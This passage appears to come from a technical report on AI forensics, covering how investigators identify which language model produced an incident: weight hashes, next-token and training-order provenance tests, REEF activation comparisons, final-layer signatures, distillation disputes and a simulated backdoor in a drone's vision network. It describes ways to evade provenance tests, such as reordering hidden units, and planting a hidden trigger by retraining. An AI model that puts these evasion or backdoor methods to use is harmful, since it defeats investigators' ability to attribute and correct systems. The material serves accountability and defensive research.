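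If every response came with a signed, timestamped hash of the weights, an investigator could compare the hash from the incident with a current one. This would reveal small updates that a statistical test might miss, and it would work for mixtures of models because each response would have its own record. The record would also need to cover the system prompt, settings, retrieved documents and tools to identify the whole deployment.

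A signature doesn't stop a dishonest provider from running one model and signing the hash of another. Trusted hardware can help, because it isolates the software and signs a statement of what it has loaded. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model this way on a single Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the extra security reduced tokens per second by less than 3%. With this approach, the investigator has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the provider has to set up the system before the incident. Even with a reliable record, anyone who wants to reproduce a withdrawn model's behaviour still needs a copy of its weights.

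## Can a model be told apart from its copies and imitators?

A hash can identify an exact copy of a model's weights, but not a copy that someone has trained further. Tests for whether one model was derived from another are very reliable when the investigator has both models' weights. Tests that use only a service's answers are often right, but some wrongly identify one model as derived from another when the two were merely trained on similar data. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is a separate problem because the imitator can write like the original without sharing any of its weights.

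### What copies and imitators inherit

| Relationship | How someone makes the new model | What it shares with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Copies the weights | Everything except the deployment |
| Fine-tuned descendant | Trains the original further | Slightly changed weights, many next-token choices and traces of the original training data |
| Merged model | Averages the weights of several related models | Some of each parent's weights and habits |
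| Pruned model | Removes layers or units from the original | The parts that remain |
| Distilled model | Trains another model on the original's outputs | Style, content and sometimes a false name, but no weights |

A model can belong in two of these rows. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on answers written by Llama, so the copy descends from Qwen but learned its style from Llama. A test of its weights should point to Qwen, while a style classifier might well point to Llama, and both results would be informative.

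A correct match can also fail to identify the system responsible. Llemma, a model for mathematics, descends from CodeLlama, which descends from Meta's Llama 2. If Llama 2 is the only one of the three in the candidate set, a good test of descent will match Llemma to Llama 2, although Meta didn't make Llemma. The result narrows the search only to Llama 2's many descendants.

*Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports that research by the technology company Cisco found that country-of-origin labels can obscure which earlier models a product depends on, along with the behaviours and security risks it may have inherited. A company that bans Chinese models could therefore still be running a model derived from one under another developer's name.

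### Agreement on the next token

Fine-tuning usually leaves many of a model's choices unchanged. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, used this to build a black-box test of descent:

1. Software generates short random prompts that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be a poor prompt because nearly every model continues it with "be".
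2. The suspect system and the candidate parent each give their most probable next token, and the investigator calculates how often they agree.
3. The investigator also calculates how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which resemble the candidate in purpose but are not ancestors of the suspect.
4. A statistical test checks whether the suspect agrees with the candidate more than with every control, by a larger margin than chance would explain.

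Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 60% of prompts and with the closest control on 50%. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time with 50 prompts, but less than 0.001% of the time with 1,000 prompts.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a public model library. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of its claims of descent were correct. When they chose prompts on which the known models disagreed, they got similar accuracy with only 500 prompts. Most services charge little for such short answers, though a single query to a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 can cost more than a dollar.

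On the larger of two collections, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of descendants found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of correct claims from 95% to 92%. With more data, the test picks up weaker resemblances, some of which have causes other than descent.

The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct claims fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other. Two medical models, for example, may agree because both learned the same terminology. If all the controls are general-purpose models, that agreement can look like evidence that one medical model was derived from the other.

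These results come from downloaded models with at most 4 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to a large commercial model behind a long system prompt. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, but someone who knew about it could alter the suspect model's outputs to reduce the agreement.

The test also relies on one candidate standing out. A merged model may resemble two parents about equally, and the test then finds no match. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a method that repeatedly finds a model significantly more similar to the suspect than expected, sets it aside and tests the rest, until no such model remains. The models set aside should include every truly related model with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

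### When unrelated models agree

Two models can agree closely because they learned from the same data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with Pythia, a family of open models made for research. Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B-deduped come from separate training runs, the second on a version of the same data with duplicates removed. They chose the same next token 79.8% of the time. A model fine-tuned from Pythia-1.4B agreed with it only 77.1% of the time, and ten models from other families agreed with it 49–65% of the time.

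With those ten models as controls, Nikolić and colleagues' test would classify the two Pythia models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from the models' training data, which may have increased their agreement. A p-value this small makes chance an unlikely explanation for the extra agreement, but it doesn't rule out shared training data.

### The order of the training data

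Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test avoids this problem by using the order of the training data, which two separate training runs would not share because developers usually shuffle it. A model tends to memorise passages from late in training slightly better than those from early on. A descendant inherits this pattern, but an unrelated model trained on exactly the same passages in a different random order should not show it.

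The investigator takes many passages *x* from the candidate's training data and notes each one's position *t* in the order. The suspect system assigns each passage a probability, and so does an unrelated reference model, whose role is to correct for the fact that some passages are easier to predict than others. The test then calculates the rank correlation between

log *p*(suspect, *x*) − log *p*(reference, *x*)  and  *t*.

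Suppose there are four passages, in positions 1 to 4, and the adjusted probabilities rank them 1, 3, 2, 4 from lowest to highest. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. In practice the correlations are much smaller, between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 could easily arise by chance with a hundred passages, but almost never would with a million.

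The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of 41 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo, another open family. The three descendants that the test detected least clearly had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text than the models they came from. The test also got the difficult Pythia case right. The p-value against Pythia-1.4B's training order was about 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the genuine descendant and 0.96 for the separately trained model.

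It also exposed an apparent labelling error. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8B-deduped was trained on the data with duplicates removed. Its probabilities did not correlate with the order of that data, but they correlated very strongly with the order of the original data (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). Researchers had been using this model to study how training works.

The main obstacle is that the investigator needs the training data in its original order, which developers of commercial models rarely publish. Developers can run the test themselves, and Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that they could disclose the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

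Cost is the other obstacle. The researchers estimated that a test with 64 million tokens, typically enough for a p-value below 0.001, would cost about $179 at GPT-4.1 mini's prices in May 2025. The test would involve 8 million passages and 56 million one-token answers, which a provider would probably notice. If the service doesn't report probabilities, the investigator can estimate them from its answers. On one OLMo model, a single answer to each of 3 million prompts gave a p-value of 0.00016.

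The order in which a model saw its training data can also leave traces in text it has already written. One version of the test counts the phrases that a text shares with each part of the training data. Even for an unmodified model, it needed at least hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than a single incident is likely to leave. A second version repeats the last stage of the candidate model's training several times with the data in new orders, then checks whether the disputed text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. That is impressive for perhaps 500 words of text, but this version requires the training data and considerable computing power.

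### Comparing weights

An investigator who has both models' weights does not need to infer descent from behaviour. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) treat two models as independent if their training started from separate sets of random weights. Such models are independent even if they trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other's outputs, but two descendants of the same base model are not.

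The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units being arbitrary. These units calculate the intermediate values in each layer. If two units in a layer swap places and keep all their connections, the model's outputs don't change. So in two independently trained models, unit 7 of one is no more likely to resemble unit 7 of the other than to resemble unit 500. Fine-tuning leaves the units in place, so a descendant's unit 7 still resembles its parent's.

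One way to get a p-value is to shuffle one model's units 99 times and measure the distance between the two models' weights after each shuffle. If the original weights are closer than all 99 shuffled versions, the p-value is 0.01. A faster method pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then checks whether paired units have the same positions. Even a layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and real layers have thousands of units, so a perfect match is very unlikely to happen by chance.

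Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2 7B, which gave 69 related pairs and 141 independent ones. The faster test identified every related pair, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. This included pairs with Llemma, which had been trained on 750 billion more tokens since Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

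Output comparisons did worse on the same models. CodeLlama's next-token probabilities differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the probabilities of two independently trained models did. Extensive fine-tuning can therefore prevent a behavioural test from detecting a model's descent, even when it remains obvious in the weights.

Someone who wants to hide a copy can reorder its hidden units after fine-tuning. The model works exactly as before, but its hash changes and its units no longer line up with the original's, so the position test will probably not detect the copy.

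Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that doesn't depend on the order of the units. In most current language models, each of the relevant units has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up". The test pairs units across the two models by their gate activations, then again by their up activations. If the models are related, both rounds should produce the same pairs. To disguise a unit, someone would have to move its two sets of weights separately, which would change what the model computes.

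This second test has no mathematical guarantee about false positives, but its results for the 141 independent pairs were distributed much as true p-values would be, and its results for every related pair were close to zero. It still worked after Zhu and colleagues replaced individual layers with new ones trained from scratch to do the same job. It also works on pairs of models with different architectures and can trace individual parts of a model. For example, it identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

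Neither test shows which model came from which. An investigator would get a low p-value whether model A came from B, B came from A, or both came from a third model. Release dates, saved copies from earlier in training and developers' records can help decide between these possibilities.

### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, an anonymous author using the name HonestAGI published an analysis on GitHub suggesting that the model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B.

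Zhang (2025), in the business publication TMTPost, describes two pieces of evidence. The first was a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters, the weights that control how a model relates each token to earlier ones. The second was a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said that it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that the architecture contained important innovations. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared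 from GitHub, though The Decoder found a copy in a web archive.

The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of the Qwen team's code, but a company can run its model with another company's code and still train the weights from scratch.

The correlation of 0.927 is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how high unrelated models score. Weights might follow similar patterns from layer to layer in many models because developers use similar architectures and training methods. Suppose the spread of the weights in four successive layers is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 10, 14, 15 and 19 in another. The correlation is 0.98, but it reflects only that the spread grows with depth in both. Comparing distributions also discards the most useful information, which is whether particular units in one model correspond to particular units in the other.

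Both pieces of evidence have innocent explanations, so they justify suspicion but don't prove copying. Huawei's denial doesn't settle the matter either. Since both models are open, a unit-by-unit comparison such as Zhu and colleagues' second test would be much more informative. The difference in architecture complicates this, because Pangu Pro MoE is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of its parts. Anyone making the comparison should first try it on mixture-of-experts models whose ancestry is known.

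### The accusations of distillation

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, partly through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from. It also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

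These allegations are specific, but the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no account records, sample requests or output comparisons that an outsider could check. The DeepSeek entry also gives inconsistent dates. It says DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The advisory itself dates R1's release to early 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain part of this, but not why the stated period ends before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. The error is a reason to want the underlying records, though it doesn't show that the main accusation is false.

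China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones. Chen and Li (2026) add in the state-run Global Times, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, that the advisory gave no evidence. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Researchers outside the government also pointed to a lack of evidence when US officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 earlier in the year, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*.

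In February 2026, according to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes one case of illicit distillation that involved its most capable class of models.

A provider's records can show what an account asked, how often and what it received. Linking the account to a company requires further evidence, such as payment details or network addresses. Showing that the company trained a particular model on the answers requires still more evidence, ideally the company's own training data.

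### Can outputs prove distillation?

A model's outputs can show that it resembles another model. The best frontier model that Desai and colleagues tested usually identified earlier Kimi releases as Moonshot's but misidentified Kimi K3 as Claude. This sudden shift suggests that Moonshot changed its training data, and it fits the US allegation.

Evidence from outputs doesn't show how the data reached Moonshot. Claude's writing is widely available on the web, and a developer could also have used a public collection of its answers or bought one from a supplier. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that some labs used exchanges harvested from users, so a lab might train on Claude's answers without having asked the questions. Outputs alone can support a claim of distillation, but they can't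 prove that a particular company ran a particular campaign.

Planted answers would be stronger evidence. If a provider gave a suspicious account unusual false answers to a few hundred obscure questions, and another company's model later repeated them, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence. The provider would still have to rule out that the answers had leaked or that the account's owner had sold them.

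An investigator's main risk is blaming the imitated model for what its imitator wrote. A scam message that reads like Claude's work may have come from Kimi K3, so the list of candidates should include known imitators. If the weights are available, testing whether one model's weights derive from the other's can help to tell a copy from an imitator. If the weights are independent, similar writing points to distillation or shared training data.

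Measures against distillation could also interfere with forensic tests. The three agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, and The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way of knowing. An investigator who sends thousands of odd prompts from a new account could easily look like a distiller, and the altered answers might make a model fail to match its own reference. It would be safer to arrange the test with the provider first, or to repeat part of it from an ordinary account.

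## What do internal activations reveal about a model's identity?

An investigator who has the weights of two models can usually tell whether the models are related by comparing the weights directly. Investigators can also compare activations, the values a model calculates as it runs, even between models of different sizes. Activations are good evidence of a model's family, but separately trained models can also have similar activations, and recent tests found much closer resemblances between such models than the best-known study did. An investigator without full access may still learn something from a service's token probabilities, which depend on the model's final layer, or from the memory of the computer that ran the model.

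### Recording activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token (4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B). These numbers are the activations. To record them, the investigator runs the same inputs through the suspect and a reference model, using software that saves the lists at chosen layers. Researchers often keep only the list for the last token of each input, because it is computed from the whole input. With 200 inputs, the result for each model is a table with 200 rows and thousands of columns, one for each unit, or neuron.

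Comparing the two activation tables column by column doesn't work, because the order of a model's units is arbitrary and someone who wants to hide a copy can change it. They can also double the output of some units and halve the weights applied to it. Pruning may also remove columns. The table for Sheared-Llama 1.3B, a pruned version of Llama 2 7B, has only 2,048 columns.

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Llama 2 7B's activations. It was right 80% of the time on that model, 74–76% of the time on four models derived from Llama 2, and no more often than chance on four unrelated models. The derived models had evidently inherited something recognisable. However, such a classifier needs the same number of activation dimensions in the same order, so pruning or reordering them defeats it.

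### Centred kernel alignment

Their solution was to compare how each model relates the inputs to one another. If the reference model treats two questions as similar and a third as different, a copy should do the same, whatever the order of its units. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures this. Let *X* be the suspect's table and *Y* the reference model's, after subtracting each column's average from its values. In the notation of *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026),

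CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

The table *Y*ᵀ*X* has one entry for every pairing of a reference neuron with a suspect neuron. Each entry is the product of the two neurons' values for each input, summed over all inputs. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose there are four inputs and each model has two neurons:

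| Input | Reference | Copy with neurons swapped | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 | −2, −1 |
| 3 | −2, 1 | 1, −2 | −2, 1 |
| 4 | −2, −1 | −1, −2 | 2, −1 |

The first neurons of the reference and the copy have a correlation of 0, so comparing the models column by column would miss the match. For CKA, pairing each reference neuron with each copy neuron gives 0, 16, 4 and 0, whose squares add up to 272. Each model paired with itself also gives squares that add up to 272, so the score is 272 / (√272 × √272) = 1. Pairing the reference with the unrelated model gives 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the score is 16/272, or about 0.06.

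Multiplying all of a model's activations by the same number doesn't change the CKA score either, but rescaling neurons by different amounts does. For example, halving the reference's first neuron and doubling its second would lower the score from 1 to 0.47. Zhang and colleagues describe CKA as unaffected by "column-wise scaling", but their proof covers only multiplying every column by the same factor.

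### The original REEF results

REEF (representation encoding fingerprints) uses linear CKA to test whether one model descends from another. The main experiments compared suspect models with Llama 2 7B on 200 examples from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers first compared every layer of Llama 2 with every layer of each suspect. The average score was 0.96 for fine-tuned and quantised versions of Llama 2, and 0.24 for unrelated models such as Qwen1.5, Baichuan 2 and Mistral. Layer 18 alone separated the two groups better, with 0.997 against 0.22, so the remaining tests used only that layer.

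| Suspect | How it was made | Score against its source |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | Fine-tuning on 370 million tokens | 0.999 |
| Code Llama 7B | Fine-tuning on 500 billion tokens | 0.995 |
| Llemma 7B | Fine-tuning on about 700 billion tokens | 0.996 |
| Sheared-Llama 2.7B | Pruning, no further training | 0.928 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B | Pruning, then further training | 0.968 |
| EvoLLM-JP 7B | Averaging the weights of three models | 0.937 to 0.964, depending on the parent |
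| FuseLLM 7B | Combining the next-token probabilities of three models | 0.9996 for Llama 2, 0.67 and 0.62 for the other two |

These scores are impressive, especially for Llemma, which the simple weight comparisons in the same study failed to identify. REEF also gave high scores to models with up to 90% of their parameters removed, though models that had lost that many predicted text very poorly.

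The merging results need more caution. Zhang and colleagues count scores of 0.67 and 0.62 as successful identifications of FuseLLM's other two sources, but unrelated models also scored in that range in later tests. For another merged model, FuseChat, the paper reports 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991. The same table lists these three scores for three pruned models, which may be a copying error.

The researchers also tried to evade their own test by fine-tuning a small model, OPT-1.3B, to look different from the original. Its similarity to the original didn't fall when they also trained it to do a useful task. When they trained it only to look different, it lost the ability to write and could produce output such as "and and and". However, the training pushed apart the models' final token scores, not the activations at the layer that REEF uses, so targeting that layer directly might work better.

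### How REEF performed in later tests

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran REEF on LeaFBench, a test collection that they built and that the developers of SetPrint later used. REEF's AUC was 0.896, well above the 0.776 that Han and colleagues got from answers alone but below the 0.99 of the two weight-based methods in the same test. Comparing weights took about as long, so an investigator who has the weights should normally start by comparing them. Activations are more useful if pruning has changed the shape of the weights, or if a provider will run inputs and share the results but won't release the model.

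REEF's accuracy depended on how the model had been modified. Its AUC was 0.99 for instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests) and 0.94 for merging, but about 0.85 for other full fine-tuning, quantisation and distillation. The quantisation result is surprising, since storing weights less precisely should barely affect how a model relates its inputs. The source model mattered even more. REEF's AUC was 1 for Mistral 7B but only 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, on which it had done very well in 2024.

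REEF is also better at identifying a model's family than its immediate parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested it on 22 suspect models with documented parents, using up to 19 candidates for each, including siblings and other close relatives. REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. An investigator could reasonably treat the top three as leads, then use release dates, documentation or a comparison of weights to choose between them.

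The most serious criticism of REEF is that it can falsely match unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated REEF's procedure on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, using 200 TruthfulQA inputs and layer 18. Related pairs scored 0.843 on average, and unrelated pairs averaged 0.718. Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5, the level below which REEF treats models as unrelated. The two groups' score ranges also overlapped, so no threshold could separate them perfectly.

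Wu is an author of both 2026 papers, and each proposes a method that competes with REEF, but Shao and colleagues had also found REEF less reliable than the original study suggested. The average score for unrelated models was 0.22 in one study and 0.72 in the other, although both used the same layer number and question set. An investigator therefore can't take a threshold from a published paper. They need to score several pairs of models known to be unrelated, using the same inputs as in the case, to see how high unrelated pairs can score.

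### Why unrelated models can match

Part of the problem is statistical. CKA in effect compares two tables that record how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, including each input paired with itself. When there are many more neurons than inputs, random activations make every input look very similar to itself and almost equally unlike all the others. The self-comparisons then dominate both tables and make them look alike. Tang and colleagues found a CKA score of 0.976 between two independent sets of random numbers, each with 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons.

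A standard correction that leaves out the self-comparisons reduced the score for the random numbers to 0.001. But for the 14 real models, it only lowered the average from 0.718 to 0.646 for unrelated pairs and from 0.843 to 0.801 for related pairs. Even with the correction, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B scored higher with Qwen2.5 7B (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). The same company made all three, so they may have more in common than most "unrelated" models, but neither base model came from the other.

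The rest of the resemblance seems to be real. In a separate comparison, Tang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.69 among seven unrelated base models. When they replaced all the weights with random ones and kept the architectures, the average fell to 0.46. Similar architecture therefore explains some of the resemblance, and training adds more, perhaps because models that learn similar tasks from similar text come to organise that text in similar ways.

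*TokenPrint* (2026) provides further evidence, using a different measure of similarity near the end of the model. Among the relationships it compared, average similarity was highest between Pythia models that were trained on identical data but shared no weights. These pairs scored up to 0.51, compared with an average of 0.22 for unrelated models. The same kind of resemblance caused errors in tests of next-token agreement, so adding a CKA score to such a test may reproduce those errors rather than reveal them.

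Real descendants can also score lower than the 2024 results suggest. *FNF* (2026) reports CKA scores between 0.74 and 0.998 for fine-tuned variants of Llama 2 7B Chat. The lowest is barely above Tang and colleagues' average for unrelated models, though the two studies used different set-ups. *FNF* also reports scores of 0.37 and 0.42 for two models with the same architecture as Llama 2 but trained from scratch on other data.

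The gap between derived and unrelated models depends partly on the choice of inputs. In the original REEF study, it was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups. *SELF* (2025) warns that someone could exploit this dependence to support a false claim that an independent model is a copy of their own. If a company accuses a rival of copying, a neutral party should therefore choose the inputs.

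Newer methods look at other aspects of the activations. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares models by how their attention to earlier tokens changes between two prompts with conflicting meanings. In one test, the average score was 0.99 for 11 related models and 0.16 for eight unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues' TrFP measures how much each layer changes the activations and how far they have moved from their starting point, because two models may arrive at similar activations by different routes. Both methods look promising, but REEF also looked promising when only its developers had tested it.

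### Signatures in the final layer

Most outsiders can't record activations, but some services report the model's probabilities for possible next tokens. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) showed how these probabilities can identify the model's final layer.

Just before producing an answer, almost every current language model rescales its last list of activations to a standard length, which places the list on the surface of a sphere. The final layer then multiplies the list by a fixed set of weights to give each token in the vocabulary a score, which stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. Each model has its own weights, so each model's scores lie on a different ellipse. Taking the logarithms of the reported probabilities recovers the scores, apart from a constant that is easy to remove.

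Suppose a model had only two activations, which it always scaled to a combined length of 1, and its final layer then doubled the first and tripled the second. If an output has the scores (1.2, 2.4), undoing the final layer gives (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of exactly 1, so the output fits this model. The scores (1.6, 1.2) would give (0.8, 0.4), which has a length of about 0.89, so this model can't have produced them.

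Finlayson and colleagues tested this on outputs from four open-weight models: OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss. The true source was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished the final OLMo 2 from a copy saved slightly earlier in training. The check needed the probabilities for only one token position, and it didn't need the prompt or the rest of the model's weights.

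However, someone has to know the ellipse. Anyone can calculate it from the final layer of an open-weight model, but an outsider would have to reconstruct a closed model's ellipse from its outputs. Finlayson and colleagues did this reconstruction for a model with 1 million parameters and 64 activations in its final list. Reconstructing the ellipse for a list of *d* activations takes about *d*(*d* + 3)/2 outputs, which is 2,144 for that model and 8.4 million for one with 4,096 activations. At September 2025 prices, they estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. By a rough extrapolation, calculating the 70-billion-parameter model's ellipse from those outputs would take thousands of years.

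This difficulty also makes the signature hard to fake. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the law could require providers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party, who could check if a provider denied producing a harmful output. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) points out that the earlier work showed that the ellipse is hard to reconstruct, but didn't prove that an output couldn't be faked some other way. It proposes using the order in which a model ranks its tokens instead. This order is harder to forge but changes completely if anyone alters the weights, so it would suit a check for one exact version but not a search for fine-tuned copies.

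Most incidents leave no record of the model's output probabilities, because a saved chat contains only the text. In 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to these probabilities, and only for a few models. A match also identifies only the final layer. If someone fine-tuned the earlier layers and left the final layer unchanged, the new model's outputs would still lie on the original's ellipse.

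Zeng and colleagues use probabilities to look for a model's parent instead. Their method needs only the probabilities of the answers A, B, C and D to 971 multiple-choice questions, each in its original form and with 13 small changes to the wording or layout. It compares how these changes shift the probabilities in the model and in its possible parent. The method ranked the true parent first in all 22 test cases, compared with 15 for REEF. The result is somewhat fragile. The method got 18 to 20 cases right when the researchers reordered the answers, and 19 when they based each comparison on 100 questions instead of the 25 that produced the strongest reactions.

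### Recovering a model from memory

A model's weights have to be in a computer's memory while the model runs, so an investigator who reaches the machine in time may be able to copy them. *AI Psychiatry*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper, describes recovering a model from a memory image (a copy of the memory's contents at one moment) and running it again. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this "reanimation". They list it as an option for investigators with only black-box access, but it requires access to the machine, and success gives the investigator a white-box copy.

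A copy of the computer's memory could reveal more than the files on its disk. A model that keeps learning after deployment may have weights in memory that nobody has saved, and a scammer could load a model from an encrypted file that investigators can't open. Once the model is running in a laboratory, investigators can compare its weights with those of known models or record its activations on REEF's inputs.

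The investigator must copy the memory while the program is still running, because ordinary memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and restarting the program may load different weights. The investigator also needs control of the machine. Police can get this when they seize a computer in a scam compound, but a large commercial model may be spread across many processors in a data centre, where only the provider could make the copy. The copy shows what was in memory when it was made, which may differ from what was there during the incident.

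### Activations from the incident itself

REEF compares new activations, which an investigator records by running the model on standard inputs. The activations from the incident itself are usually gone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count them among the shortest-lived evidence, along with the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. Operators rarely save either. Investigators who reach a running system should therefore copy both before the logs and files, which will probably still be there an hour later.

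Losing the original activations often matters little for identification, because an investigator can produce new ones from any suitable inputs if the weights are unchanged. It matters more when the investigator wants to know why the model acted as it did. With the same weights and the complete input, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, they can run the model again and get activations very close to the originals, with only small rounding differences. If the system prompt is missing or the provider has updated the model, the new activations may be of little use for explaining the original decision.

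Activations can't distinguish between two users of the same model. If a bank and a scammer both run an unmodified copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the two copies will have a CKA score of essentially 1 on any set of inputs. Finding out which of them sent a message requires account records, server logs or the device that sent it.

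## Can test data link a suspect system to a particular incident?

Investigators who know which model a suspect system runs still have to establish whether that system caused the incident. They can give it inputs like those in the incident and check whether it acts the same way, but a match is weak evidence unless other systems would have acted differently. In small experiments on image-recognition networks, such tests exposed most of the tampering that researchers had hidden. Replaying an incident with a language-model agent can show how readily the model repeats its behaviour, but other models often do the same when they start from the same point.

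### Comparing the suspect with other systems

If *D* stands for the decisions observed in the incident and *x* for the inputs that led to them, the test that Schneider and Breitinger proposed compares

*P*(*D* | *x*, suspect) with *P*(*D* | *x*, another system).

Suppose a delivery drone dropped a parcel on someone. In tests with similar scenes, the suspect drone drops its parcel 30 times in 100, and an ordinary drone of the same type does so once in 100. The incident is then about 30 times as probable if the suspect was involved as if an ordinary drone was (a likelihood ratio of 30). If ordinary drones also dropped their parcels 30 times in 100, the test couldn't distinguish the suspect from them.

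An incident usually contains too few decisions to estimate these probabilities, so investigators have to generate more data. They also need control data that differs from the incident in only one respect. For the drone, that could mean photos of the victim and photos of other people in the same place, light and clothing. If the drone chooses to drop a parcel for 30% of the victim's photos and 1% of the others, it is reacting to the victim. If the rate is 30% for both, it probably has a general fault in telling people from landing areas.

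### An invented drone attack

Schneider and Breitinger tried this approach on an invented case. In it, a parcel drone is meant to release its load when its camera shows a landing area, but an attacker has retrained the vision system so that a particular person also triggers the drop. The investigators have the drone and some public training images, but not the images the attacker used.

To simulate this, Schneider and Breitinger used CIFAR-100, a public collection of small photos in 100 classes, such as "baby", "clock" and "streetcar", which belong to 20 broader categories. They chose one class at random to stand for the landing area and another for the attacker's target. They then trained 30 small networks in each of three ways:

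- **No tampering:** only landing-area images trigger the drop.
- **Replacement:** only the attacker's images trigger it.
- **Enhancement:** both kinds of image trigger it.

They kept three further classes out of the training data for the investigation. One came from the same category as the landing area, one from the same category as the attacker's target, and one from neither. If the attacker had used "man", for example, the investigator might have "woman". This imitates an investigator whose pictures resemble the attacker's but aren't the same.

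The simplest check is accuracy on the public images, where the right answer is known.

| Training | Error on all classes | Error on landing-area images |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Replacement | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Enhancement | 0.44 | 0.42 |

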